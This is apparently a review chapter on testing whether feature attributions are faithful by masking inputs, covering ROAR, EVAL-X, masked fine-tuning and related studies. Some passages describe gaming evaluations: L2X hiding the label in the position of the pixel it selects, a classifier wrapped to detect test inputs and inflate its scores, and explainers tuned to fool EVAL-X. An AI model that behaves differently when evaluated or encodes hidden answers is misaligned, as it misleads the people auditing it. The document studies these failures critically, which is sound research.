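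Song and colleagues also suggest that the problem extends to every test that changes the input and measures the effect on a model. The inequality applies that widely because it concerns only the maps. The advantage of solid masks, however, depends on the fill and the scoring model, and it may reverse when grey pixels are fed to an unchanged network. In the original ROAR study, scattered grey pixels ruined the accuracy of an unchanged network, but a new network trained on such images still classified them well. Song and colleagues' experiments also cover only images. They expect that redundancy in time series and graphs could cause similar biases, but text has no obvious equivalent of a smooth patch of sky.

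For images, a stricter control would be random noise blurred until its masks are as solid as the attribution method's. If the method beats this control in ROAR, solid masks alone don't explain its score, and it is finding pixels that matter for the label. These need not be the pixels that f uses.

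## A separate evaluator trained on random masks

In ROAR, the new network trains on images masked by the attribution under test, so it can learn what those masks reveal about the label. A scoring model trained only on random masks can't learn this, because the masks are unrelated to the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a model, called EVAL-X. After being trained once for each dataset, it can score any attribution method, even on a single input.

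### A digit recognised from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to expose a fault in methods that use a trained network to produce explanations. Such a method trains two networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes the whole input and chooses a few features, which serve as the explanation. The predictor then predicts the label from those features alone. Training rewards correct predictions, and the researcher either penalises each selected feature or caps their number.

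Jethani and colleagues applied one of these methods, L2X, to MNIST digits and limited it to one pixel per image. Its predictor classified 96.0% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels. The brightness of a single pixel cannot identify a digit that well. The selector had learned to recognise the digit and encode it in the position of the chosen pixel, so that one position might mean a 3 and another a 7, and the predictor had learned to decode the position.

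The position of a single selected pixel can carry such a code. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the position of one pixel among 784 can carry up to 9.6 bits. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best pair of networks under a penalty never selects more than one feature. When the label is uncertain, the networks can encode probabilities too. There are over 300,000 possible pairs of pixels, and each can stand for a different forecast.

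The code can also hide a feature that matters. In an example from the same paper, doctors should assess a patient with chest pain from heart scans if the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if the level is normal. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the appropriate image and pass only that image to the predictor. The predictor can infer the level from the kind of image it receives, so the explanation leaves troponin out. Jethani and colleagues simulated three datasets like this, in which the sign of one feature determines which of two formulas produces the label. That feature matters in every case, but L2X selected it only 24% to 62% of the time, and INVASE, a similar method, 38% to 47%.

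Retraining does not expose either fault. If a researcher keeps only the selected pixel in every training image and trains a new network on those images, as in ROAR's reversed test, the new network can learn the same code.

### Why random masks remove the code

EVAL-X is a network q that predicts the label from whatever features are visible. Its training objective is

maximise over q: E[log q(Y | X_R)]

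Here R is the set of visible features. Each feature is in R with probability 0.5, independently of the input, the label and the other features. Hidden features take a value that never occurs in the data, so the network can distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one.

With D features there are 2^D possible sets R, all equally likely, so the objective is the unweighted average of one score per set. Because R is drawn independently of the data, the examples paired with any given set are a random sample, and R carries no information about the label. For each set, the average log score is therefore highest when q equals the true distribution given the visible values, P(Y | X_R = x_R). The mask identifies the set, so a single network, if flexible enough, can match these distributions for all the sets.

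The second step fails in ROAR because an attribution chooses the mask. Images that share a mask are therefore not a random sample, and the best forecast is P(Y | X_R = x_R, mask = R). The extra condition allows a network to infer the label from the mask.

To see how close a real network comes to the optimum, Jethani and colleagues returned to their simulated data. The data have only 11 features, which make 2,048 possible feature sets, so they could train a separate model for each set and compare the results with EVAL-X. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EVAL-X scored 0.001 to 0.027 lower than the separate models. The explanation methods ranked in much the same order under both, though the two weakest swapped places on one dataset.

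### What EVAL-X detected

Jethani and colleagues compared four methods on MNIST. For each, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping its accuracy within 5% of the full network's. REAL-X, their own method, trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and then trains the selector to find pixels that help this predictor. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

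| Method that selected the pixels | Its own predictor | EVAL-X, on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

Given only the single pixel that L2X selected, EVAL-X was about as accurate as always guessing the same digit. BASE-X and REAL-X share an optimisation procedure, so the 30-point gap between them is good evidence that joint training causes the problem. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate with L2X's selections, while EVAL-X was 54.0% accurate. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. They put REAL-X first almost every time, although their ranking measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

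REAL-X had an advantage in this comparison because its selector trained against a predictor with the same objective as EVAL-X. It still lost seven points when EVAL-X replaced that predictor, probably because the selector had also adapted to the quirks of that predictor.

The lower scores are harder to interpret than the proof suggests. If each of 784 pixels is visible with probability 0.5, a training image has about 392 visible pixels, give or take 14. An image with one visible pixel is practically certain never to occur in training, so it is out-of-distribution for EVAL-X. One pixel carries little information about a digit, so the verdict on L2X is surely right. The verdict on INVASE is more doubtful. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE selected much the same pixels whatever the digit. A set of pixels that hardly varies cannot encode much, so most of the 93.1% should have come from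 the visible values, and an ideal evaluator would have scored close to that. Part of the drop to 50.3% may therefore reflect EVAL-X's difficulty with sparse images. The check against 2,048 models could not reveal this problem, because with 11 features every set comes up often in training.

### Learning from labels or from the model's outputs

EVAL-X's objective does not include the explained model f. At its optimum, EVAL-X gives the probability of the label given the visible features, which is a fact about the data. It is therefore suited to asking whether the single pixel L2X selects is evidence for the digit. L2X's predictor received only that pixel, so in one sense the pixel is a faithful account of that network's input, but its value is no evidence for the digit.

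To bring f back in, one can use a surrogate, which trains on f's outputs instead of the labels. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, train a surrogate g to minimise the squared error

E[(f(X) − g(X_S))²]

with the set S drawn independently of the input. A single guess for a varying quantity has the lowest squared error when it equals the average, so the best g returns E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the same average that observational Shapley values use. *Explaining by Removing* sets this objective beside the one for labels, and they differ only in the target. Frye and colleagues also draw the sets so that every number of visible features is equally likely, which gives their surrogate practice on sparse inputs that EVAL-X lacks.

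The two-feature example, in which model A outputs x1 and model B outputs x2, shows the effect of changing the target. The table gives A's output when hidden features are set to 0, and the probability ideal evaluators assign to a 1.

| Visible features | A, hidden features set to 0 | Surrogate of A | Surrogate of B | Label evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 = 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.8 |
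| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

Suppose only x2 = 1 is visible. Model A with x1 set to 0 outputs 0, as it would for any value of x2. The label evaluator gives 0.8, because the label is 1 in 80% of such cases. The surrogate of A gives 0.74, which is A's average output over the same cases. Revealing x2 raises the surrogate's prediction from 0.5 to 0.74, so x2 appears to influence A even though A does not use it.

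The surrogate still works better here than the label evaluator, because it scores the correct feature higher for both A and B. The label evaluator's accuracy is 0.8 when an explanation of B correctly keeps x2 and hides x1, but 0.9 when an explanation wrongly keeps x1. The surrogate of B matches B's output in every case when given x2, but in only 74% of cases when given x1.

That will not always happen. Suppose a model averages a student's marks in ten subjects and ignores an eleventh column, the head teacher's overall rating. If the rating follows the average closely, a surrogate can predict the model's output better from the rating than from any single mark. An explanation limited to one feature then scores best by naming the rating, even though the model ignores it.

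Frye and colleagues produced a real case of this kind with US census records. They trained a network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when a person's recorded sex was switched. The new network had the same test accuracy and agreed with the old one on over 98.5% of the data. Interventional Shapley values gave sex no credit in the new network. Observational ones explained the two networks similarly and still credited sex. (For this experiment, Frye and colleagues estimated the average with a generative model of the data instead of a surrogate.)

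They regard this as a strength, because networks that behave alike on real people have the same bias, even if their formulas differ. But the penalty did stop the second network from responding to a change in the sex column alone. A surrogate cannot detect this, because it learns only from f's outputs on real records.

The surrogate can also depend only on the data rather than on f, as observational Shapley values can. This happens when f gives the true probability of the label for every input, and the surrogate then matches an ideal EVAL-X. Frye and colleagues confirmed this on a survey of drug use, where a random forest predicted whether a person had taken LSD based on their use of ten other drugs. They explained the forest with observational Shapley values, then calculated a second set by training a new forest for each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the features. The two sets of values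 agreed.

### Judges and explainers that adapt to each other

Hase and colleagues train the task model itself on random masks. They object that EVAL-X is a separate model, so its scores may not reflect whether an explanation is faithful to the model that performs the task.

The reply is that an evaluator cannot detect an encoded answer if it has adapted to the explainer. L2X's own predictor is the task model, and it scores 96.0% on the single pixel. This is a good reason to use a separate evaluator when the selector and predictor train together. It is a much weaker reason when the explanation comes after f has finished training, because f cannot have learned a code from the explainer. The reply requires only that the evaluator be independent of the explainer, and a frozen f meets that condition, though unfamiliar masks may still make its predictions unreliable.

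A fixed task model can also be an unreliable evaluator because its developer can rig it to produce good explanation scores, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that detects whether an input is an intact review, the explanation alone, or the review without the explanation. The program passes intact reviews to the classifier, so those predictions stay the same, but for the other inputs it outputs whatever confidence would improve the score. For explanations based on attention weights, the drop in confidence in a deletion test rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For randomly chosen words it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 for LIME, a popular attribution method, on the unwrapped classifier. If someone else trains the evaluator, the model's developer cannot rig it this way.

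However, the explainer can adapt to the evaluator. Hsia and colleagues did this in two ways, using film reviews on which the classifier was 92.5% accurate. Their first method counts how often each word appears in positive and in negative training reviews. It then selects the words in a given review that most favour the classifier's predicted label. It uses nothing from the classifier except this prediction, so it would give the same explanations for any classifier with the same predictions.

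| Words selected | Accuracy of EVAL-X, in percent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 83.7 |
| 20 | 89.4 |
| 50 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 92.4 |

Jethani and colleagues treat a sharp drop from the method's own accuracy as a sign that the explanation encodes the answer. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at 10%, and by that rule these explanations pass at ten words or more.

The second method searches the review for a word that makes EVAL-X output the predicted label. With direct access to EVAL-X, one word is enough to match the classifier's accuracy. To do without that access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of EVAL-X from different random seeds and combined their votes. This is easy because the training procedure and data are public. The resulting explanations passed the accuracy test when they contained 50 or more words.

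Hsia and colleagues conclude that EVAL-X fails at the task it was made for, but whether it does depends on what counts as encoding. They apply the word to any explanation built from the predicted label alone. Jethani and colleagues describe a narrower fault, in which the selector's choice of features reveals the answer but the values of those features are no evidence for it. Words such as "great" are evidence for a positive review, so EVAL-X is right by its own standard to predict the label from them. The first method shows that a high score is almost no evidence of how the classifier works. Hsia and colleagues make a similar point when they describe EVAL-X as more about justifying the label than explaining the model. The second method is more damaging, since a word can pass just because several evaluators share a mistake about it.

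### When part of the input predicts better than all of it

Even a perfect evaluator can give inflated scores if the explainer has access to the true label. In the two-feature example, no model given both features can be right more than 90% of the time. Suppose an explainer passes the evaluator only one feature, choosing one that points to the true label whenever possible. The evaluator then fails only when both features are wrong, which happens in 2% of cases, so it reaches 98% accuracy from half the input.

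Here the evaluator gives the probability that would be correct if the feature had been chosen at random. It has not learned a code, but the explainer has left out the opposing evidence. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls this label leakage and gives the example of a hospital note that reads "pt denies chest pain". A patient might have a 55% chance of readmission given the whole discharge summary, but the chance may appear to be 80% if the explanation leaves out "denies".

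Many popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, can leak in this way because they compute a separate attribution for each class, and researchers often use the one for the true class. Jethani and colleagues prove that such an attribution can make the label more predictable from part of the input than from all of it. They also prove that this cannot happen on average if the attribution depends only on the input. The evaluator's forecast is then computed from the input alone, and no such forecast can have a better average log score than the true label probabilities given the whole input.

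Using the predicted class instead of the true one satisfies this condition, because the prediction comes from the input. A single explanation can still mislead. For example, if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the probability that the label is 1 is 69%, but an explanation that shows only x1 makes it look like 90%.

They tested ten attribution methods on electrocardiograms, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. For each dataset they trained one evaluator on random masks, then revealed a growing share of the features, highest-ranked first, and recorded the log-likelihood of the true label. When the attributions used the true label, many of the methods on all three datasets scored higher with part of the input than with all of it. An imperfect evaluator could also produce this pattern, for example by handling small sets of features better than large ones. To check for this, they ran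 two new methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, that do not depend on any class and so cannot leak on average. These rose only slightly above the score for the full input, which suggests that leakage caused most of the other methods' excess.

With predicted labels, the ranking depended on the dataset. Their earlier method REAL-X did best on the electrocardiograms, at −0.068, but Grad-CAM was almost level at −0.069. FastSHAP-KL had a clearer lead on the retinal photographs. LIME and a version of SHAP led on the discharge summaries, but by less than the uncertainty.

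Jethani and colleagues recommend these curves for measuring how much of a fixed model's performance a subset of features explains. They call their evaluator a surrogate, but its objective uses the label distribution, so the curves describe what such an evaluator can predict, not what the fixed model can. They did check that the evaluator performed as well as the original model on full inputs. The ideal label evaluator would pass that check against model A, since both are right 90% of the time when both features are visible. But with only x2 visible, the evaluator is right 80% of the time, while A, with x1 set to 0, is right only 50% of the time.

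## Language models trained to accept masks before they are deployed

A developer can avoid any mismatch between a model and its evaluator by training a single model on both complete and masked inputs. Researchers then test its attributions by masking inputs to the same model that people will use.

In 2021, Hase and colleagues proposed training text classifiers to accept masked inputs before deployment, which they called counterfactual training. Their reason was different from the one that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain. They think Hooker and colleagues' reason is weak when only one trained model is involved, because it is then clear that the masking changed the output.

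### What an unfamiliar mask adds to a score

Hase and colleagues object instead that importance scores computed on unfamiliar inputs are "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect. In their view, people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. On unfamiliar inputs, the score also reflects the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the designers' settings, because the training data has not corrected their influence there.

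Suppose the classifier in their example, which learns the sentiment of single words, is 99% confident that "great" is positive and 99% confident that "awful" is negative, to use made-up numbers. A word's importance is how far this confidence falls when the mask token replaces the word.

| Network | Probability of "positive" for the mask token | Score for "great" | Score for "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
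| Ordinary training, one random seed | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary training, another seed | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Training that includes masked words | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The first two networks respond identically to every word, yet "awful" appears ten times as important as "great" in one, and the reverse is true in the other. The third network was trained on the mask token with positive and negative labels equally often, so it learned to output 0.5 for that token. Its scores depend on both the words and the balance of labels in the data.

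The example supports the argument, but it doesn't show that the influence of random seeds is itself a fault. Seeds also affect which features a network learns to use on ordinary inputs, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. If one network relies on the animal in a photograph and another on the background only because their starting weights differed, a faithful attribution must reflect that difference. The mask token is a problem because its arbitrary output enters the score of every word, and a reader will mistake it for a property of the word.

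The premise about what people expect is also open to question. Hase and colleagues have in mind a typical person who has heard that these scores identify features "important" to a decision, and they accept that people's expectations will differ. For example, a bank that often receives application forms with blank fields may want to know how its model reacts to a blank, whether or not the model learned that reaction from data.

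### Training on masked copies

In counterfactual training, Hase and colleagues double each training batch by adding a copy of every text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They use random masks because computing an attribution can take hundreds or thousands of runs of the model, which would be too slow to repeat throughout training. The 0.7-point drop in accuracy applies to complete texts.

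They first measured how random masking affected the models' accuracy. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and compared several removal methods, including deleting tokens, substituting the mask token, and blocking attention to the removed tokens. The choice of method greatly affected ordinary models. On one dataset of film reviews, replacing tokens with a vector of zeros gave an accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask token. Counterfactual training raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between methods; the largest reported gap was 2.23 points. This improves tests of reliance, whose results otherwise depend on an arbitrary replacement value.

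They then scored explanations with two common measures. If f is the model's confidence in its original answer, then

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(only the selected tokens)

comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the selected tokens)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness. It also has low sufficiency, because the selected tokens alone should preserve the answer. Hase and colleagues averaged sufficiency over explanations that keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the text, and comprehensiveness over explanations that remove those shares. The table gives the scores, in percentage points of confidence, for a random search that tries many sets of tokens and keeps the best one. Besides SNLI, the datasets are BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), Evidence Inference (findings of medical trials), FEVER (claims to check) and MultiRC (reading comprehension).

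| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, mask-trained | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, mask-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |

Comprehensiveness is worse for the mask-trained model on every dataset, by up to 24 points. On SNLI, an ordinary model is slightly more confident with a few selected words than with the whole text, while a mask-trained one loses 15 points of confidence. Hase and colleagues explain that the scores are easier to optimise when inputs are unfamiliar, because a search can more easily find a set of tokens that pushes the confidence to 0 or 1. They warn developers not to prefer ordinary models for being "more easily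 explained" when the advantage comes from accidental behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Comprehensiveness may also have fallen because retraining changed how the model uses the words. A model trained on reviews with most of the words missing learns to get the label from whatever remains, so it may keep its answer after losing "great" because it has learned to use "liked" instead. It would then really rely less on "great" than the ordinary model does. Both effects probably contribute, and the scores cannot separate them because the two models differ both in their familiarity with masks and in how they have learned to use the remaining words.

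The results also give some indirect evidence about random seeds. Hase and colleagues trained ten models of each kind per dataset and reported 95% intervals that cover variation across seeds and test examples together. For comprehensiveness, the interval is narrower for the mask-trained models in 39 of 40 comparisons (eight explanation methods on five datasets). For sufficiency, it is wider in 17 of the 40. The narrower comprehensiveness intervals are expected if their argument is right, but these models also had smaller comprehensiveness scores, which could narrow the intervals by itself. A direct test would be to explain the same texts with all ten models of each kind and compare how much the scores vary across seeds.

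The training does not cover every mask in the test either. The masked copies keep at most half of the tokens, while most of the comprehensiveness tests keep 80% to 95%. A search also looks for unusual sets of tokens, which random masking may rarely produce. Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that counterfactual training completely removes the influence of seeds and designers' choices.

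### Incomplete contexts for a model that predicts the next word

In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea to models that generate text. They look for the smallest set of earlier words from which a language model would still predict the same next word. Checking every set would take too long, so they add one word at a time, always the one that most raises the probability of the predicted word, and stop when the predicted word becomes the most probable.

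Masking requires a language model to make sensible predictions from scattered words, and OpenAI's GPT-2 did not. Given only the word "the" at any position but the first, it predicted another "the" as the most likely next word. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the largest version they used, with 774 million parameters, on incomplete contexts. Half of the time they gave it the full context. Otherwise they drew the number of visible words uniformly from one to the maximum, then chose that many words at random. Hiding each word with a probability of one half would not have worked, because with 1,024 positions, 99% of the contexts would have had between 464 and 560 visible words.

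The fine-tuning took 15 hours on one graphics processor. The model's perplexity on new text, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, fell from 18.3 to 17.1, though Vafa and colleagues attribute the drop to a test set that resembled the fine-tuning data. In sentences built to contain one relevant word and a long distraction, the explanations averaged 7.1 tokens for the fine-tuned model and 13.1 for the original. The shorter explanations are easier to read, but they describe the fine-tuned model, and the original GPT-2 needed more words before it gave the same answer.

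### Masking at every rate

Madsen and colleagues' Recursive ROAR tests an architecture rather than a particular model. In 2024 they published masked fine-tuning, a method for testing a single model. It starts from a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. Such a model can already handle the mask token, but the token usually appears in only 12% or 15% of positions during training, and the model may lose this ability when developers fine-tune it for another task.

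Masked fine-tuning leaves half of each batch complete. For each text in the other half, it picks a masking rate uniformly at random between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. The model therefore also trains on rates between the four fixed ones that Hase and colleagues used. The validation set used to decide when to stop training also contains both complete and masked copies. Madsen and colleagues call the result a "faithfulness measurable model", which means only that researchers can measure how faithful an explanation of the model is. A given explanation may still be unfaithful.

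The experiments covered two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with five random seeds each. On average, masked fine-tuning did not lower performance on complete texts, but training only on masked texts did. The experiments also included fully masked texts, which reveal only their length. On these, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with masked fine-tuning met this baseline, while ordinary fine-tuned models fell below it.

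The method roughly doubled the number of passes through the data needed for training. The larger RoBERTa also sometimes failed to train properly on bAbI tasks 2 and 3, two sets of artificial stories. In the worst case, three of five runs failed. Madsen and colleagues suspect the training settings, which came from work on other kinds of text, but they did not tune them.

### Testing whether the masks are familiar

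Training a model on random masks does not guarantee that an attribution method's masks will resemble the ones it was trained on. An attribution method may mask every emotional word in a review and leave the grammar intact, which random masking will rarely do. Madsen and colleagues therefore added a statistical test called MaSF, which other researchers had developed for images.

The test first runs the model on randomly masked validation texts and records the range of values its internal activations take. It then runs the model on texts masked by an attribution method and calculates a p-value for each activation, the probability of a value at least this unusual if the text came from the same distribution as the randomly masked texts. It combines these into one p-value for each text and one for the whole test set. Madsen and colleagues repeated this for every attribution method and every share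 of masked tokens, and treated a result below 5% as evidence that the masked texts came from a different distribution.

Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. The ordinary model also passed on BoolQ, perhaps because the dataset's 7,542 training texts were too few to make the model forget the mask token. A few mask-trained models, including the one for bAbI task 2, failed when every token was masked. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to the test, since the validation set contains very few fully masked texts, and note that the models still performed as well as they should.

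That explanation is plausible, but it means that Madsen and colleagues trust the test when it passes and overrule it when it fails. A pass is also limited evidence, because the test starts by assuming familiarity. As they say themselves, a pass means only that no evidence against that assumption was found. And because the test examines activations one at a time before combining the results, it could miss a text that produces ordinary values in an unusual combination.

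### Nine attribution methods scored on the same model

Once a model has been trained to accept masks, testing faithfulness takes little compute. Madsen and colleagues follow the steps of Recursive ROAR but never train a new model. When they mask words and recompute the attribution, it still describes the same model, so a method isn't scored on how well it explains a different one.

They compared nine attribution methods, six of which use gradients. Two others use leave-one-out, which masks each token in turn and records the change in the output. The last, beam search, looks for the masking order that most damages the output. Most methods have a signed version, which ranks tokens by how strongly they support an answer, and an absolute version, which ranks them by the strength of their effect in either direction.

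The table shows the relative area between curves, in percent, for the smaller RoBERTa. As before, a random ranking scores 0, and the maximum should be about 100. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews.

| Attribution method | SST2, mask-trained model | SST2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI task 2, mask-trained model | bAbI task 2, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
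| Gradient times input, absolute | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | – | 65.7 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Signed methods can score above 100 by leaving misleading evidence behind. If a positive review calls a film moving but slow, masking "moving" leaves "slow", and the model may switch to the wrong answer. Its accuracy then falls below chance. The model is behaving as it was trained to, but signed methods can exploit this, unlike absolute methods, because they separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Madsen and colleagues let readers decide whether comparing the two kinds is fair.

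Across the datasets, leave-one-out and beam search generally did best. This test favours them because they find important tokens by masking, which is also how the test checks those tokens. Beam search directly optimises the quantity that the test measures, so a high score confirms only that it found a damaging order of masking. The gradient methods lacked this advantage, which makes their results more informative. The worst of them, the signed gradient times the input, did worse than random on SST2.

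Every method that both tests scored did better on the mask-trained model than under Recursive ROAR. Madsen and colleagues suggest that this may be because a model trained with missing words has better-behaved gradients, and because their test does not let a new model learn the label from the masks. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since the models also differ. They did not measure faithfulness on ordinary fine-tuned models, because they consider masking invalid there, so these results do not show how much the training improved the explanations and how much it changed the test. They also say that their scores vary less than those of Recursive ROAR, but their 95% interval is wider in four of the six direct comparisons above.

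### Two models that differ only when something is masked

A developer who deploys the mask-trained model can use these scores directly. If a conventionally trained model is already in use, training a copy of it with masks produces a second model, and the scores describe that copy rather than the model someone wants to explain.

Equal accuracy does not close this gap, and neither would identical answers to every complete input. In the two-feature example, Model A and the mask-trained model give the same answers to complete inputs, but only the mask-trained model switches to x2 when a mask hides x1.

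| Change to the input | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of the mask-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| x1 shuffled among the cases | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 masked | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The two models give the same output for every complete input, including inputs with shuffled values, so no comparison on complete inputs can tell them apart. They differ only under masking. (A has no mask token, so its mask is the value 0.)

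Vafa and colleagues trained two networks on strings of 17 random zeros and ones, each followed by an equals sign and whichever digit was more common. One network trained only on complete strings, and the other also trained on strings with missing digits. Both had a perplexity of 1.8 on complete strings. When given only a few digits, however, the first network was far too confident about the answer, while the second was appropriately uncertain.

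In the table, the mask-trained model loses 0.4 when x1 is shuffled and 0.1 when x1 is masked. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures how completely x1 controls the output when it is visible, while the second measures what the model loses when it can detect that x1 is missing and switch to x2. Madsen and colleagues liken masked fine-tuning to training on two tasks, ordinary performance and support for masks. A network may use a different method for each task, with the mask token as the signal to switch. Hsia and colleagues built such a switch on purpose to inflate explanation scores. Training could create one unintentionally, and a statistical test would still classify the masked inputs as in-distribution.

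Mask training on labels also tends to make different models behave more alike. Its ideal result is the same as EVAL-X's and depends only on the data, so two models that reached it would get the same scores on every masking test. To reach it, Model B, which reads only x2 although x1 predicts the label better, would have to start using x1. That may suit a developer, but an investigator who wants to know why B rejected someone last year needs to examine B as it was then.

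Such an investigator often cannot change the training anyway. The owner of COMPAS keeps the model secret, and an outside auditor of a bank may be able to submit records but not retrain the model. Madsen and colleagues list this among their method's main limitations, because developers have to think about explanations before they build the model. They add that doing so is increasingly a legal expectation, citing the European Union's "right to explanation" for automated decisions.

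### Familiar masks as a condition of faithfulness

A paper from August 2026 goes further and makes mask training part of what faithfulness means. It comes from Guide Labs, a company whose team includes Andreas Madsen, the lead author of masked fine-tuning. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution method faithful only if it meets two conditions. Under "agreement", its scores must predict the effect of changing the input to within a stated tolerance:

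|observed change in output − change predicted by the attribution| ≤ ξ

"Validity" requires the developer to have trained the model on the altered inputs that define the attribution, or to have explicitly adjusted the training to handle them. An attribution made by masking words in an ordinary language model fails this condition, even if it exactly predicts every change in the output.

Validity is a useful rule for designing tests because developers can use it to decide which inputs to include in training. But if it is part of the definition of faithfulness, an ordinary model has no faithful explanation based on unfamiliar masks, however well someone understands the model. This is odd, because an explanation can accurately reflect a model's reasoning, as Jacovi and Goldberg require, whatever the model was trained on. It is also hard to reconcile with Hase and colleagues' point that a fixed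 model's response to a mask is a fact about that model. However, meeting the condition does not always require special training. Setting x1 to 0 is already valid for model A, because 0 is a normal value of x1 and A saw it in training with both values of x2.

The company's model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and learned to handle masks during its main training instead of in a later fine-tuning stage. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked tokens at every masking rate. Most large language models predict one word after another and never see a mask. The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The model also contains a layer of human-readable concepts, so the benchmark gap does not isolate the effect of mask training on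 performance.

Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients to find out which words in a prompt mattered, starting from the mask token instead of the usual blank. The training they describe uses whole tokens, so it covers only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real word, although they describe the whole path as states that the model trained on. The points in between are blends, such as 40% "[MASK]" and 60% "court", which puts most of the path in doubt under their own validity condition. Masking one word at a time, which is how they formally define input attribution, would meet that condition more clearly.

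They also interpret the mask as "no information at this position", but the model is trained to predict which token belongs there. If a prompt mentions "the Supreme [MASK]", the model can probably infer "Court", so masking the word will change the output little even if the model uses the word whenever it is visible. A natural check would be to mask words and compare the change in output with the attribution. The paper's four interpretability metrics instead test the concept layer, for example whether it detects the right concepts and how much of each prediction passes through it.

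## What image models learn differently from occluded images

A network trained on photographs with missing patches usually classifies such photographs better than an ordinary network trained on intact ones. It may have learned only to ignore the grey squares and still recognise a dog by its face, or it may have learned to use the legs and tail as well because the face was so often missing. In the first case, we can also learn a good deal about the ordinary network by testing the mask-trained one. In the second, we would be testing a network that uses different parts of the image to classify the dog.

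### Why equal accuracy settles little

Developers usually check that mask training hasn't harmed accuracy on intact photographs, but this is a weak check on which features a network uses. Two networks that are each right on 76% of images can give the same answer on all of them, or on as few as 52% if they never err on the same image. Even networks that agree on every real image can use different features, as with the two equally accurate models that use different copies of one feature.

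Gradient maps can differ even more. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any two-class model, we can build another that gives every input the same label but has almost arbitrary gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever x1 is positive. We can build a second model whose score is sin(x2) + 2 when x1 is positive and sin(x2) − 2 when it is negative, with a steep ramp in between. Because sin(x2) stays between −1 and 1, the sign of the score, and hence the label, still depends only on x1. But away from the ramp, the gradient attributes the score entirely to x2.

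The example also limits what a comparison of maps can prove. Both models give the same label to every input, masked or not, so measuring their reliance on each feature by accuracy gives the same result for both, even though their gradient maps may be completely different.

### Three measures and a baseline

Since no single comparison is enough, a researcher can combine three:

- Agreement of predictions is the share of intact images to which both networks assign the same class. It is easy to measure but does not reveal the reasons for an answer.
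- Rank correlation of attributions compares the order in which two maps rank the regions of an image. With n regions and a difference in rank of d for each, Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. It includes any errors of the attribution method.
- Similarity of internal representations compares the activations in a layer. The units of two networks don't correspond one to one, so the researcher can record which images have similar activations within each network and correlate the two patterns. A layer may also hold information that the final answer never uses.

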